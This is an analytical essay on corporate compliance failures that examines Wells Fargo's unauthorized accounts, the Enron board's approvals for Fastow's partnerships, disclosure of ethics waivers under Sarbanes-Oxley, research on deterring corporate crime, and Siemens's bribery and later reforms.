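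On September 8, 2016, Wells Fargo settled with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the city attorney of Los Angeles. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016) gives the bank's estimate that, from May 2011 to July 2015, employees opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers might not have authorized. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 people for such practices since January 2011. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

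Wells Fargo's penalties were $100 million to the CFPB, $35 million to the Comptroller and $50 million to Los Angeles, the CFPB (2016) reported. The Comptroller objected to unsafe and unsound sales practices in an incentive program that the bank had not adequately monitored or controlled, according to BankersOnline's *Wells Fargo sales incentives lead to $185M in CMPs*.

Most of the accounts cost customers no money directly. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred fees totaling about $2 million, or roughly $24 each, and about 14,000 of the cards incurred another $403,145. The bank also gained little. It told investors how many products its average customer had, which was about 6, and removing all the suspect accounts would have lowered that figure by at most 0.04. Krawiec's argument that companies may tolerate violations because the violations are profitable therefore fits this case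 poorly. Tolstedt and Raphaelson tolerated low-quality accounts because they feared that stricter rules would also reduce good sales.

### What managers knew and when

Managers had many warnings. The table lists some that the directors described.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Almost a whole branch in Colorado had cheated in a sales promotion | Several employees left. The bank's insurer made an exception so that it could keep others, and a task force wrote new training |
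| 2004 | An internal investigator reported that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating | The report went to the chief auditor and others, but apparently no further |
| 2011 | Thirteen dismissed employees in California wrote to the chief executive, John Stumpf, that managers condoned the practice | The bank set up another task force |
| 2012 | A project team advised Tolstedt's senior managers to stop raising goals | They lowered the 2013 goals slightly and added training and monitoring |
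| 2013 | The *Los Angeles Times* described cheating in local branches | The bank lowered goals again, to a level that was still unachievable |
| 2015 | Los Angeles sued the bank | Managers told a board committee about 230 dismissals but left out the much higher total it had asked for |

In a 2004 report, the investigator had recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them. The investigator noted that two other banks dismissed far fewer people for cheating after changing their incentives. Wells Fargo dropped its goals 12 years later.

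In November 2013, Stumpf asked how many employees the bank was dismissing. The answer was about 1% a year, and he concluded that the other 99% were behaving properly. Raphaelson called the figure "mind boggling" because it was so low. But the figure included only the people the bank had caught. If the bank caught one in five cheaters, 5% of employees cheated each year. Annual turnover was at least 30%, so the people who cheated were partly different from one year to the next.

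In early 2014, the board first heard sales misconduct described as a "noteworthy" risk. The directors say they did not learn that the bank had dismissed 5,300 people until the settlements in September 2016, though they have an interest in saying so. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the directors' report largely ignored the board's central role. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) reports that ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, recommended replacing all 12 continuing directors who had been on the board when the fines were announced.

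### Why the controls failed

Discipline fell almost entirely on people in the branches. Between 2011 and 2015, only nine employees above branch manager lost their jobs or resigned after an investigation of sales misconduct, and the most senior was two levels above a branch manager. The bank then hired new bankers and gave them the same kind of goals. Some managers who moved to another branch took the methods with them.

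The threat of dismissal also gave bankers reasons both to cheat and not to cheat. To use invented numbers, suppose losing the job would cost a banker $20,000, and the bank dismisses 30% of bankers who miss their goals but catches and dismisses only 10% of those who cheat. An honest banker who can't meet the goal expects to lose $6,000, while a cheat expects to lose $2,000. More training would not change this calculation. The bank would have to catch more than 30% of the cheats or stop dismissing people who miss their goals. A company can therefore dismiss 1,000 people a year for cheating and still give the rest a reason to cheat.

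The people who were supposed to check the Community Bank had little power over it. Claudia Russ Anderson, its risk officer, reported to Tolstedt and had only a secondary reporting line to the bank's central risk department. Michael Loughlin, Wells Fargo's chief risk officer, could ask questions but could not order changes. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told him that the goals were unrealistic, and in September 2012 he asked whether the emphasis on selling more products led to poor sales and high turnover. Tolstedt then told Stevens to stop talking to him.

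The auditors mistakenly treated a large number of dismissals as evidence that the controls worked. In December 2013, they rated the Community Bank's system for detecting sales misconduct "Effective" because it found violations and the bank dismissed those responsible. A year earlier, they had concluded that the bonus plans were adequately balanced, but they had mainly read the plans and had not interviewed any bankers about the plans' effects.

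Other departments dealt with each complaint separately. The human resources department had records of dismissals, complaints and turnover but never combined them to measure the problem. The lawyers who handled claims by dismissed employees focused on what each lawsuit might cost. In 2013 they found that all such cases over the previous year and a half had settled for less than $1 million in total, which made the problem seem minor. Some lawyers recognized that sales pressure was the cause, but the legal department's leaders did not treat the cases as a possible pattern of illegal conduct.

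### Penalties since 2016

Wells Fargo ended its sales goals for branch employees on October 1, 2016, and introduced bonuses based on customer service. Wells Fargo (2017) announced that its board had cancelled or taken back more than $180 million in executives' pay by April 2017. In the latest round, the board took $28 million from Stumpf and $47 million from Tolstedt.

In February 2020, the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Justice Department and the SEC. Prosecutors promised not to pursue criminal charges if the bank kept to the agreement for three years. This time the bank admitted that, between 2002 and 2016, unrealistic goals had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts and other products without customers' consent or under false pretenses. It also admitted that top managers of the Community Bank had known of such practices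 as early as 2002.

The Comptroller banned Stumpf from banking for life in January 2020 and fined him $17.5 million. Loughlin paid $1.25 million. Tolstedt agreed to a ban and a $17 million penalty in 2023. She also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination by hiding the problem from regulators, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She was not convicted for setting the sales goals. In January 2025, the Comptroller ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million.

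In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. This cap was probably the restriction that mattered most to the bank, and the Federal Reserve lifted it in June 2025. Dodd Frank Update's *OCC terminates 2016 Wells Fargo consent order over illegal sales practices* (2024) reports that the Comptroller ended its 2016 order in February 2024, and puts the number of unauthorized accounts at more than 3 million.

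### Targets, enforcement or leaders

The January campaigns are some of the best evidence that the targets caused misconduct. The employees, managers and code were much the same in January as in other months, but the daily targets were higher. In every year from 2008, customers put money into a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than in an average month. An account without money in it isn't necessarily unauthorized, and customers may have less to deposit after Christmas. But witnesses described the campaign as a breeding ground for bad behavior.

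As sales goals became harder to meet, the share of new accounts with money in them fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Better detection could explain some of the rise in allegations, but the decline in funded accounts did not depend on reports of misconduct.

The recovery is harder to attribute to the targets alone, because it started while the bank still had them. By 2016, customers were putting money into more than 95% of new accounts, and the number of employees losing their jobs over sales misconduct had fallen from a peak of 447 a quarter to 162. The bank had lowered its goals somewhat, but it had also increased monitoring and made funded accounts count toward bankers' bonuses. Two witnesses said that around 2013 or 2014 it told managers to stop dismissing people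 for missing their goals. Journalists, and later the city attorney, were also watching the bank. The data can't separate these causes, so better enforcement may have helped.

Differences between regions suggest that local leaders mattered too. Pam Conboy took Arizona from last to first in the bank's regional sales rankings within two years, partly through intense pressure. She or some of her subordinates encouraged bankers to sell customers duplicate accounts. Arizona and California had the most cases of suspected simulated funding, in total and per employee. Tolstedt held Conboy up as a model for other regions.

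Stevens comes closest in this case to an honest leader with an impossible target, the situation where the culture and pay views differ most. She repeatedly objected to the goals, but her region continued to lead the bank in sales misconduct. This favors the view that targets can override a leader's example, though her region already had an aggressive sales culture when she took over, and many managers stood between her and the bankers.

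The targets therefore explain much of the cheating, but it lasted so long because of senior leaders' choices. They could have changed the goals at any time, and they had information about the risk. In 2004, Tolstedt herself wrote to Stumpf that a bank that rewarded bankers only for sales per day was "asking for trouble".

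## Whether codes bind the people at the top: Enron and executive waivers

Wells Fargo dismissed thousands of branch employees for cheating but hardly anyone above them. At Enron, an energy company in Houston, chief financial officer Andrew Fastow asked the board for permission to do something the company's code normally forbade, and the board granted it three times.

### The code and the partnerships

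Enron was the seventh largest public company in the United States before it went bankrupt on December 2, 2001. Its *Code of Ethics* (2000) runs to more than 60 pages. In the foreword, the chairman and chief executive, Kenneth Lay, asked employees to read it "carefully and completely". Employees also signed a *Certificate of Compliance* stating that they had read the booklet and, to the best of their knowledge, followed it.

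Enron's code barred employees from making money on the side as a direct result of their jobs there. It also barred them from owning part of a business that traded with Enron, unless they had first told the chief executive in writing and the chief executive had determined that it did not harm the company's best interests.

Fastow wanted to run investment funds that would trade with Enron, using his own money and money from outside investors such as banks and pension funds. As Enron's chief financial officer, he knew which assets the company wanted to sell, how urgently, and whether anyone else would buy them. He would earn more as the funds' manager if Enron got a worse price.

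The funds appealed to Enron because an accounting rule let a company keep a separate entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and supplied at least 3% of its capital. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, found that Enron sold interests in seven assets to Fastow's funds near the end of two quarters in 1999 and later bought back five of them. The funds made a profit every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value.

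Enron also used the funds to "hedge" its investments. Hedging normally means paying an outsider to bear any loss, but the entities that promised to cover Enron's losses held mainly Enron's own shares. They could not pay if Enron's investments and shares fell together, which happened in late 2000 and early 2001. Until then, the hedges made Enron look far more profitable than it was. In the last two quarters of 2000, they supplied more than 80% of its reported pre-tax earnings.

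### Three approvals

| Board approval | Fund | Reason given | Controls promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 28, 1999 | LJM1 | To protect Enron's profit on shares in an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections | Lay and the president, Jeffrey Skilling, would represent Enron if the terms of that deal changed |
| October 1999 | LJM2 | To provide a buyer for Enron's assets that was faster and cheaper to deal with than an outsider | The chief accounting officer and chief risk officer would approve every deal, and the audit committee would review the deals once a year |
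| October 2000 | LJM3 | The presentation listed the benefits of the first two funds | Skilling would also approve every deal, the finance committee would review deals every quarter, and the compensation committee would check what Fastow earned |

The board therefore gave three approvals, but only two took effect because Enron never created LJM3. Powers and his colleagues put the second vote on October 11, while the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) puts it on October 12.

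Directors approved LJM1 in a one-hour telephone meeting, three days after receiving the proposal by fax. The meeting also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. A committee discussed LJM2 for 90 minutes before the vote. But Fastow had already approved a prospectus for investors, which his bank released within days of the vote. It named two of his subordinates, Michael Kopper and Ben Glisan, as managers of the fund, although neither had permission under the code. No director remembered asking to see the prospectus, and one who received it in the mail threw it away unread.

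It is less clear whether these approvals were waivers. Enron's managers described all three approvals as waivers in their slides. In May 2002, U.S. senators questioned five directors about this (transcript in *Senate Hearing 107-511*). Herbert Winokur, who had chaired the finance committee, insisted that the board had "applied" the code, not waived it, but admitted that he had not objected to the slides' wording.

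Winokur had a point about the first two approvals. Formally, the board was applying an exception written into the code, which required a finding that Fastow's role would not harm Enron's interests. Both times, the board ratified such a finding by the Office of the Chairman. But for LJM3, the slide described the decision directors were to ratify as one to "waive" the code, and neither investigation quotes a resolution that describes it differently.

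His defense does not cover the rule against earning outside income through one's job, which had no exception. LJM2 told investors in its prospectus that Fastow's access to information at Enron would raise their returns, so his income from the fund plainly came from his job. Finding the fund harmless did not satisfy that rule. In substance, the board gave Fastow an exemption, though a lawyer could argue that a specific exception overrides a general rule.

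Winokur also told the senators that Lay's office had found no probability of a conflict of interest. The code sets that test for employees who only want to invest in a business similar to Enron's, not work for it. Fastow could not have passed it, since the directors had openly discussed his conflict of interest. The code was stricter with an employee who wanted to make such an investment than with an officer who wanted to run a fund.

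### How the controls failed

Most directors told the Senate investigators that the controls had reassured them. Skilling thought Enron was further protected because Fastow had more money at stake in Enron than in the funds. Powers and his colleagues rejected this reasoning. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Fastow owned 0.1% of Enron and received 10% of a fund's profits. If he arranged a price that moved $10 million from Enron to the fund, he would lose $10,000 as a shareholder and gain $1 million as the fund's manager.

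Each person who was supposed to check the deals did less than the board believed:

- **The chief accounting officer,** Richard Causey, mainly checked that the right people had signed.
- **The chief risk officer,** Richard Buy, looked at Enron's risk but not at whether a deal was fair.
- **Skilling** said that he had not been required to approve the deals. His signature is missing from many of the forms.
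- **The audit committee** held two annual reviews, of half an hour at most. For the first, members had a single page that described each deal in ten words or less and omitted two of the ten deals.
- **The finance committee** held one of its quarterly reviews and then stopped.

The approval forms came with the boxes already checked, and Enron closed some deals before anyone had completed the form.

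A check of Fastow's earnings might have exposed the problem. In October 2000, the finance committee asked Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, to find out what the funds paid him. LeMaistre twice asked Enron's senior compensation officer about the outside income of all top executives. He did not name Fastow, to avoid starting gossip, and he let the matter drop when she did not provide the information.

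A year later, after newspaper reports about the funds, LeMaistre and another director called Fastow. He told them he had earned $45 million on an investment of $5 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and Enron put Fastow on leave the next day.

The directors say that managers and auditors misled them. Jaedicke (2002), in *Statement of Dr. Robert K. Jaedicke*, pointed out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had serious concerns about the funds in February 2001 but told his audit committee a week later that it had found no material weaknesses. Fastow told the finance committee that LJM2 expected a return of about 18%, but five months later he gave his investors a figure of 51%. Powers and colleagues accept that the directors could not act on information hidden from them, but fault them for examining the deals so little. Winokur, the third member of Powers's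 committee, had been a director at the time, so the other two wrote those judgments without him.

The directors and the auditors also treated each other's consent as a safeguard. In May 1999, an Andersen accountant called the idea of a fund run by the chief financial officer "terrible from a business point of view". His colleague agreed, and replied that Andersen would insist on the board's approval before accepting it. The directors, in turn, were reassured by Andersen's review.

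Enron's code did not keep executives out of conflicts of interest, whether or not they asked for permission. Fastow followed its procedure for LJM1 and LJM2, and Powers and his colleagues call the board's controls "a genuine effort". Kopper broke the code by holding a stake in LJM2 without permission, while certifying in writing, as late as September 2000, that he complied. Fastow also broke it when he put $25,000 into another partnership without clearance and received $4.5 million about two months later.

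### The duty to disclose waivers

Congress responded with Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires a public company to explain why if it has no code for its senior financial officers, and to disclose promptly any waiver it grants them. The SEC's rules extend both requirements to the chief executive. They define a waiver as the company's approval of a material departure from the code, and count a failure to act on a known violation as an implicit waiver. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, only the board or one of its committees can now waive the code for an executive.

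The definition does not cover an executive who uses an exception written into the code, because doing so does not depart from the code. On Winokur's reading, Enron would have had no waiver to disclose even under the new law.

In *Placebo Ethics*, Rodrigues and Stegemoller tested whether companies obey the rule. In a random sample of 200 public companies, they found only one waiver disclosed under Section 406 in five years. This could mean that executives rarely need waivers. To check, the researchers used reports filed under another SEC rule, which requires companies to disclose significant dealings with their executives every year, whatever their codes allow. These reports appear in the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting, according to Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers under SOX* (2010).

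The comparison found 33 apparent violations of Section 406. If all 33 were real, the companies disclosed about one in 34 of the waivers they should have. In another 70 instances, the company broke no law because its code no longer prohibited conflicts of interest like Fastow's.

Across all public companies, Rodrigues and Stegemoller found 36 waivers filed with the SEC in six years. The true number is higher, because a company may post a waiver on its website instead. Share prices generally did not react to the filings, which suggests that companies disclosed only harmless waivers, though investors may already have known about some of the deals.

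Langevoort (2010), in *Placebo Statutes?*, sees two failures in these results. The people who decide what companies disclose, presumably lawyers, don't follow the letter or spirit of the rule, and policymakers share the blame. The 70 weak codes point to a fault in the rule's design. A company has to announce an exception only when its code forbids the deal, such as a trade between the company and its finance chief, so the law gives companies a reason to weaken their codes. Rodrigues and Stegemoller would drop the duty to disclose waivers and make companies immediately disclose any deal with their top three executives, regardless of what the code says.

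Disclosure might not have stopped Fastow, Enron's finance chief. Enron's public filings mentioned that the company traded with funds he ran, though the filings were hard to understand and left out how much he earned. While the share price was rising, analysts and investors generally ignored his two roles.

### Whether codes restrain only the rank and file

Executives commit much of the most damaging fraud. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations, a group of American accounting and finance associations, examined about 200 companies that had published fraudulent accounts between 1987 and 1997. The SEC had named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 83% of the cases. In the committee's follow-up study of 347 cases from 1998 to 2007, the share was 89%. The Senate subcommittee notes that the boards of the companies in the earlier study tended to have many insiders and weak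 audit committees that rarely met.

These percentages do not show that codes restrain ordinary employees more than executives. Few people below the top can falsify a company's published accounts, so executives would dominate such cases even if they were more honest than their staff. The SEC may also prefer to pursue senior people. A fair comparison would measure how often executives and employees break the same rule when they have the same opportunity.

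Executives' power to override controls is better evidence. Auditing standards treat such overrides as a risk in every company, because the people who run the controls work for the executives. If the scanner maker's finance chief sets the bonuses of the two managers who must approve a foreign agent's contract, he can probably get both signatures.

Enron had this problem in at least 13 deals with LJM2, in which its negotiators reported directly or indirectly to Fastow. One of them, the treasurer Jeff McMahon, complained to Skilling in March 2000 that he was under pressure to make deals he thought were bad for Enron, and that resisting affected bonuses. Skilling remembered discussing only McMahon's pay. McMahon soon accepted a transfer, and his successor as treasurer helped design LJM2's most lucrative deals while sharing in the profits of another Fastow partnership.

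Fastow, Enron's finance chief, could also put pressure on people outside his department. When Enron's broadband unit was selling fiber optic cable to LJM2, its negotiators angered him by bargaining hard for Enron, and he complained that they were putting the fund in a difficult position. They asked the unit's chief executive and Causey for help, and the two men decided to improve the offer to LJM2 to satisfy Fastow. The unit still thought it had a good deal, and it later sold all the cable.

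Boards do sometimes enforce the code against the most senior person in the company. There were three prominent cases in 2025:

- **Kroger:** Rodney McMullen resigned as chief executive of the American supermarket chain in March, after the board investigated his personal conduct. The company said that the conduct was unrelated to the business but inconsistent with its ethics policy.
- **Kohl's:** The department store chain dismissed Ashley Buchanan in May, less than four months after he started. He had steered business on unusual terms to a supplier whose founder he had a personal relationship with.
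- **Nestlé:** The Swiss food company dismissed Laurent Freixe in September over an undisclosed romantic relationship with a subordinate, which broke its code.

Strategy&, the consulting arm of PwC, has counted such departures among the world's 2,500 largest public companies. In 2018, 89 chief executives were forced out, 39% of them for ethical lapses, a larger share than for poor financial results. That is about 35 people, or 1.4% of the companies, so codes do sometimes bind the people at the top. But the count covers everything from sexual misconduct to bribery, and it does not show how many boards knew of a violation and did nothing.

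### Personal and profitable misconduct

The difference between Enron and these dismissals may be who gained from the misconduct. A chief executive's secret relationship with a subordinate earns the company nothing and exposes it to lawsuits and bad publicity, so directors lose little by enforcing the code, apart from the trouble of finding a successor. But misconduct that raises reported profits also benefits the people who are supposed to stop it.

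Enron's directors received part of their pay in shares and options, so they gained when reported earnings lifted the share price. At the Senate hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman said that 10 of the 15 most recent outside directors had conflicts of interest, such as consulting contracts or ties to charities that Enron supported. In May 2000, the finance committee heard that LJM2 had produced more than $2 billion in cash flow and $200 million in earnings within six months. It also heard that Fastow spent only three hours a week on the funds, but nobody asked how they could produce those results with so little of his time.

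Buchanan at Kohl's and Fastow at Enron both had a conflict of interest over deals with their employer. The Kohl's board dismissed Buchanan, whose deals offered the company no obvious benefit, while Enron's board helped Fastow set up deals that seemed to benefit the company enormously. This fits the distinction, but the cases also differ in other ways. Fastow had told his board about his role in the funds, and the Kohl's board acted a quarter of a century later, under stricter rules, so two cases aren't enough to show which difference mattered.

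Executives who commit profitable misconduct usually lose their jobs once the authorities catch them. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) traced 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for misstating company accounts. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and employers had explicitly fired most of them. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned in September 2015, five days after American regulators accused the company of cheating on emissions tests.

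By that stage, though, the misconduct is no longer profitable. Enron suspended Fastow a day after directors learned what he had earned, but also eight days after it announced a $544 million loss tied to LJM2. A study of people whom regulators have caught can't show what boards do before outsiders find out, which is the important question. If Dyck and colleagues are right that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, many executives who commit fraud are never caught.

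Boards are not always strict about personal misconduct either. In 2019, McDonald's removed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a relationship with an employee, but let him keep a severance package worth tens of millions of dollars. The company sued him the next year after finding evidence of more relationships, and he returned $105 million. The television host whose conduct 21st Century Fox allegedly ignored attracted a large audience, so enforcing the rules against him would have been expensive. Enforcement may therefore depend more on how much the company stands to lose by it than on whether the misconduct is personal.

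The record supports the distinction as a plausible tendency, but not as an established rule. A proper test would take violations that directors knew about before any outsider did and compare how often they acted when the company was gaining and when it was not, but boards rarely release such records. The Senate subcommittee recommended that boards prohibit any arrangement in which the company trades with a business that its own senior staff own or run, rather than leave the decision to directors' judgment.

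## Whether outside enforcement makes programs work: Siemens after 2008

Directors have little reason to stop profitable misconduct unless someone outside the company gives them one. Regulators and prosecutors try to provide that reason through inspections and penalties. Two research reviews estimate how well these measures deter corporate crime. Neither covers companies' own compliance programs, so this section also looks at Siemens, a German engineering company that rebuilt its program under pressure from prosecutors on two continents.

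### What inspections and penalties achieve

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, found 265 eligible studies of what governments do about corporate crime. Of the 25 average effects it calculated, 16 pointed toward less crime, but only four were statistically significant.

The table gives their results for companies, from studies that compared companies at one point in time. Positive numbers mean less crime. "Regulatory policy" means the routine work of finding violations, such as inspections, and the budget and staff for it.

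| Measure | Average effect | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | d = 0.02 | just below 0 to 0.04 | 5 |
| Punishment | r = 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 | 10 |
| | d = 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 | 5 |
| Regulatory policy | r = −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 | 18 |
| | d = 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 | 8 |
| Several measures combined | r = 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 | 6 |

For regulatory policy, studies that compared two groups have an average d of 0.87, which would be a large effect, equivalent to an r of about 0.40 for groups of equal size. Studies that measured regulation by degree, such as the number of inspections, have an average effect slightly below zero. Simpson and colleagues speculate that too much regulation may make companies defiant. The detection confound is at least as likely an explanation, because inspectors visit troubled companies more often and record violations when they visit.

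*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and that result depended on the type of study. Combined measures had a consistent, significant effect on both individuals and companies. The researchers recommend regular inspections with a cooperative or educational component, and expect a mixture of measures to work best.

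The evidence for mixtures is weaker than it looks. The 2014 review counted a study as "combined" if it merged several measures into one score, for example by adding up people's answers about how likely they thought prosecution and inspection were. Such a score may predict behavior better than a single question simply because it measures perceived risk more precisely. The averages for companies are also close, at 0.11 for combined measures and 0.08 for punishment alone. Only one is statistically significant, but a difference of 0.03 between so few studies could easily be chance.

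Simpson and colleagues call their own findings "inconclusive" and note that weaker study designs tended to produce larger effects. The evaluation organization 3ie has high confidence in their review but low confidence in the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues. *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) uses the same project to show why pooling studies is problematic for a concept as vague as corporate crime.

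The criminologist John Braithwaite has long argued for mixing persuasion with punishment. His *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) describes the conclusions of the meta-analysis by Schell-Busey and colleagues as credible within the limits of the data. He thinks inspections are particularly important, and would rather measure harm, such as workplace injuries, than violations. This would also reduce the detection confound, because counting injuries depends less on an inspector being there to see them. Schell-Busey and colleagues discuss studies outside their meta-analysis that link inspections to fewer injuries or accidents.

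### Bribery alongside anti-bribery rules

Siemens had more than 400,000 employees and did business in about 190 countries. It sold power plants, trains and telephone networks to governments. Like the imaginary scanner maker, it also sold medical equipment abroad and disguised bribes as "consulting fees".

Until February 1999, German law allowed companies to bribe foreign officials and deduct the bribes from their taxable income. Siemens employees could collect up to a million euros at a time from "cash desks" in its offices. Germany then banned foreign bribery, and in March 2001 Siemens listed its shares in New York, which brought it under the American Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The company responded with a series of rules. The table is based on the Department of Justice's *Information* (2008), which set out the criminal charges, and the SEC's *Complaint* (2008).

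| Date | New rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | Agents must promise in their contracts to obey anti-corruption laws | Secret Swiss accounts for paying them stayed open for more than a year |
| July 2001 | Employees may not offer anyone "unjustified advantages" | The officer in charge of compliance worked on it part-time, with two lawyers |
| June 2002 | Consulting agreements should be in writing (a recommendation) | Employees often wrote them after winning the contract |
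| August 2004 | The company restricts bank accounts that employees or outsiders control | Bribes from cash and slush funds nearly stopped, but bribes through consultants continued |
| June 2005 | Compliance officers must approve consultants, and success fees are forbidden | Some employees renamed the contracts "agency agreements" |

Siemens also required two managers to sign for payments, as the scanner maker did. Some managers signed on removable Post-it notes so nobody could later tell who had approved a bribe. In other cases, Siemens paid with only one signature.

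Siemens had too few people enforcing its rules, and their duties conflicted. In 2005, the compliance office compared itself with General Electric's, which had 300 "ombudsmen". Siemens had six compliance lawyers, who also had to defend the company against accusations of bribery. Executives did not add staff in response.

Siemens's approach to discipline gave employees reason to think that paying bribes was safer than asking about them. In Italy, managers paid about €6 million in bribes to two officials of an energy company to win power plant contracts. Siemens let the managers retire with full benefits, and the finance chief of their division left with €1.8 million. An internal auditor who raised concerns about suspicious accounts in 2004 ended up working on "special projects" from home until he left.

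In May 2005, Siemens's chief compliance officer told the executive committee that a German prosecutor thought the company's program existed only on paper. Two months later he gave much the same presentation to the audit committee, but left out the prosecutor's view.

Sales pressure also contributed to the bribery. Prosecutors wrote that employees were under "tremendous pressure" to meet their goals, and that top managers never clearly said they would rather lose business than win it illegally. Reinhard Siekaczek, a manager in the telecommunications business, said in an interview republished by the Shareholder Forum (2008) that he ran a bribery budget of $40 million to $50 million a year from 2002 to 2006. He said the payments kept the unit in business and protected thousands of jobs. This is a convenient excuse, but it shows how employees could see bribery as loyalty to the company.

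The case mostly fits the window dressing view, but the August 2004 restriction on bank accounts may be an exception. Siemens paid more than $211 million in bribes through slush funds and more than $160 million in cash, nearly all of it before the end of September 2004. A general ban on bribery had changed little, consistent with the experiment in which reading an anti-bribery policy had no effect, but a rule that took away the means of paying may have worked better. Executives were also growing alarmed about the Italian case by then, so the rule may not explain the whole decline. Siemens kept paying bribes through consultants and other intermediaries, more than $982 million in all, until police arrived.

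### The scale and the penalties

In November 2006, Munich prosecutors raided Siemens's offices and employees' homes. The SEC later counted 4,283 bribes to officials between March 2001 and September 2007, totaling about $1.4 billion, or roughly $330,000 on average. The Department of Justice's *Siemens AG and Three Subsidiaries Plead Guilty to Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2008) gives a similar total of $1.36 billion for suspicious payments, but describes only $805.5 million as intended at least partly for bribes. The purpose of the rest was unknown.

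Siemens agreed to pay $450 million in American criminal fines, including $1.5 million for three subsidiaries, and to give up $350 million in profits to the SEC. Two settlements with Munich prosecutors cost it another €596 million, or about $856 million. The Taipei Times (2008) put the company's total cost of clearing its name at more than $2.6 billion.

The criminal fine was far below the range the sentencing guidelines called for. The Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum* starts with a base fine of $843.5 million. The culpability score began at 5, rose by 5 because of the company's size and its managers' involvement in or tolerance of the misconduct, and fell by 2 for cooperation. Siemens got no credit for the compliance program it had at the time. The resulting score of 8 gives minimum and maximum multipliers of 1.6 and 3.2, so the range was $1.35 billion to $2.70 billion.

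The parent company's fine was $448.5 million, a third of the minimum. Prosecutors justified the reduction by citing the company's help with other investigations, its penalties elsewhere and its "extraordinary rehabilitation". The parent company pleaded guilty to breaking the rules on accounting and internal controls, not to bribery. The Los Angeles Times' *Siemens to pay fines in criminal probe* reported that the plea kept it eligible for many US government contracts. Siemens therefore had strong reasons to build an impressive program quickly, whether or not its new leaders believed in it.

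### How Siemens rebuilt its program

Siemens hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton to investigate. The company replaced nearly all of its top leaders, including the chairman of the supervisory board, the chief executive, the general counsel, the head of internal audit and the chief compliance officer. A new member of the managing board took responsibility for legal matters and compliance.

At first, the investigators had trouble getting employees to talk. In October 2007, Siemens announced an amnesty that lasted about four months. Employees below the most senior level who told the whole truth about possible bribery would keep their jobs, and the company would not sue them for damages. The amnesty did not bind prosecutors, though Siemens promised to tell them about an employee's cooperation. In April 2008, Siemens offered case-by-case leniency to senior managers and to employees who came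 forward late. More than 100 employees gave information under the two programs, including many who had earlier lied or said too little.

A company that offers an amnesty gives up some punishment to detect more wrongdoing. Suppose the scanner maker suspects ten salesmen of bribery but can prove the case against only one. If it spares the other nine in return for their evidence, it may learn which executives approved the bribes and which agents passed on the money. But employees may come to expect another amnesty after the next scandal. Siemens limited this risk by setting a deadline and excluding the most senior people.

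Siemens expanded its compliance staff to more than 500 full-time employees. It made all 450 auditors reapply for their jobs, introduced a confidential reporting channel, and set up a committee to decide on discipline. It had begun mandatory training on the American bribery law only in 2007.

Siemens also tightened its control over payments. It stopped signing new consulting agreements and suspended payments under existing ones until it had reviewed them all, and then kept far fewer consultants. An employee who wanted to hire a consultant had to enter the details into a computer system, which assessed the risk and sent the request to the right managers for approval. Headquarters reduced the number of bank accounts and payments to outsiders, and put the rest under central control.

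To introduce the new controls, Siemens and the accounting firm PwC gave 162 Siemens businesses a step-by-step guide with deadlines. Support teams spent six weeks at each of the 56 highest-risk businesses. PwC's help alone cost more than $150 million.

Siemens also made part of its senior managers' bonuses depend on compliance. Prosecutors did not mention this in their long account of the reforms, or say whether the company had eased its sales targets. Both omissions would matter to someone who thinks pay and targets affect behavior most.

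Siemens agreed to hire a monitor for four years. A monitor is an independent person who examines a company's program after a settlement and reports to the company and the authorities. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, served as Siemens's monitor and reviewed its controls and code, with advice from an American law firm.

Officials have to judge a compliance program after the fact. Monitors partly solve this problem because they can return each year and check whether managers have fixed the faults found the year before. But the company pays the monitor, and a review of controls can miss bribes that employees hide well. Outsiders also rarely see the results. The news organization 100Reporters had to sue the Justice Department for access to the Siemens monitor's reports.

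### What shows that conduct changed

The best evidence is in the SEC's complaint. Siemens paid roughly $1.4 billion in bribes, all but $27.5 million of it before the raid on November 15, 2006. The bribes averaged about $20 million a month before the raid and $2.6 million a month in the ten and a half months after it, a drop of 87%.

A drop in recorded bribes can mean that employees hid them better, but Siemens was under much closer scrutiny. Lawyers and accountants spent 1.5 million hours on the investigation and conducted more than 1,750 interviews. If bribery had continued at the old rate, they should have found more of it. Still, the newest bribes may have been the hardest to find, since employees knew that investigators were looking.

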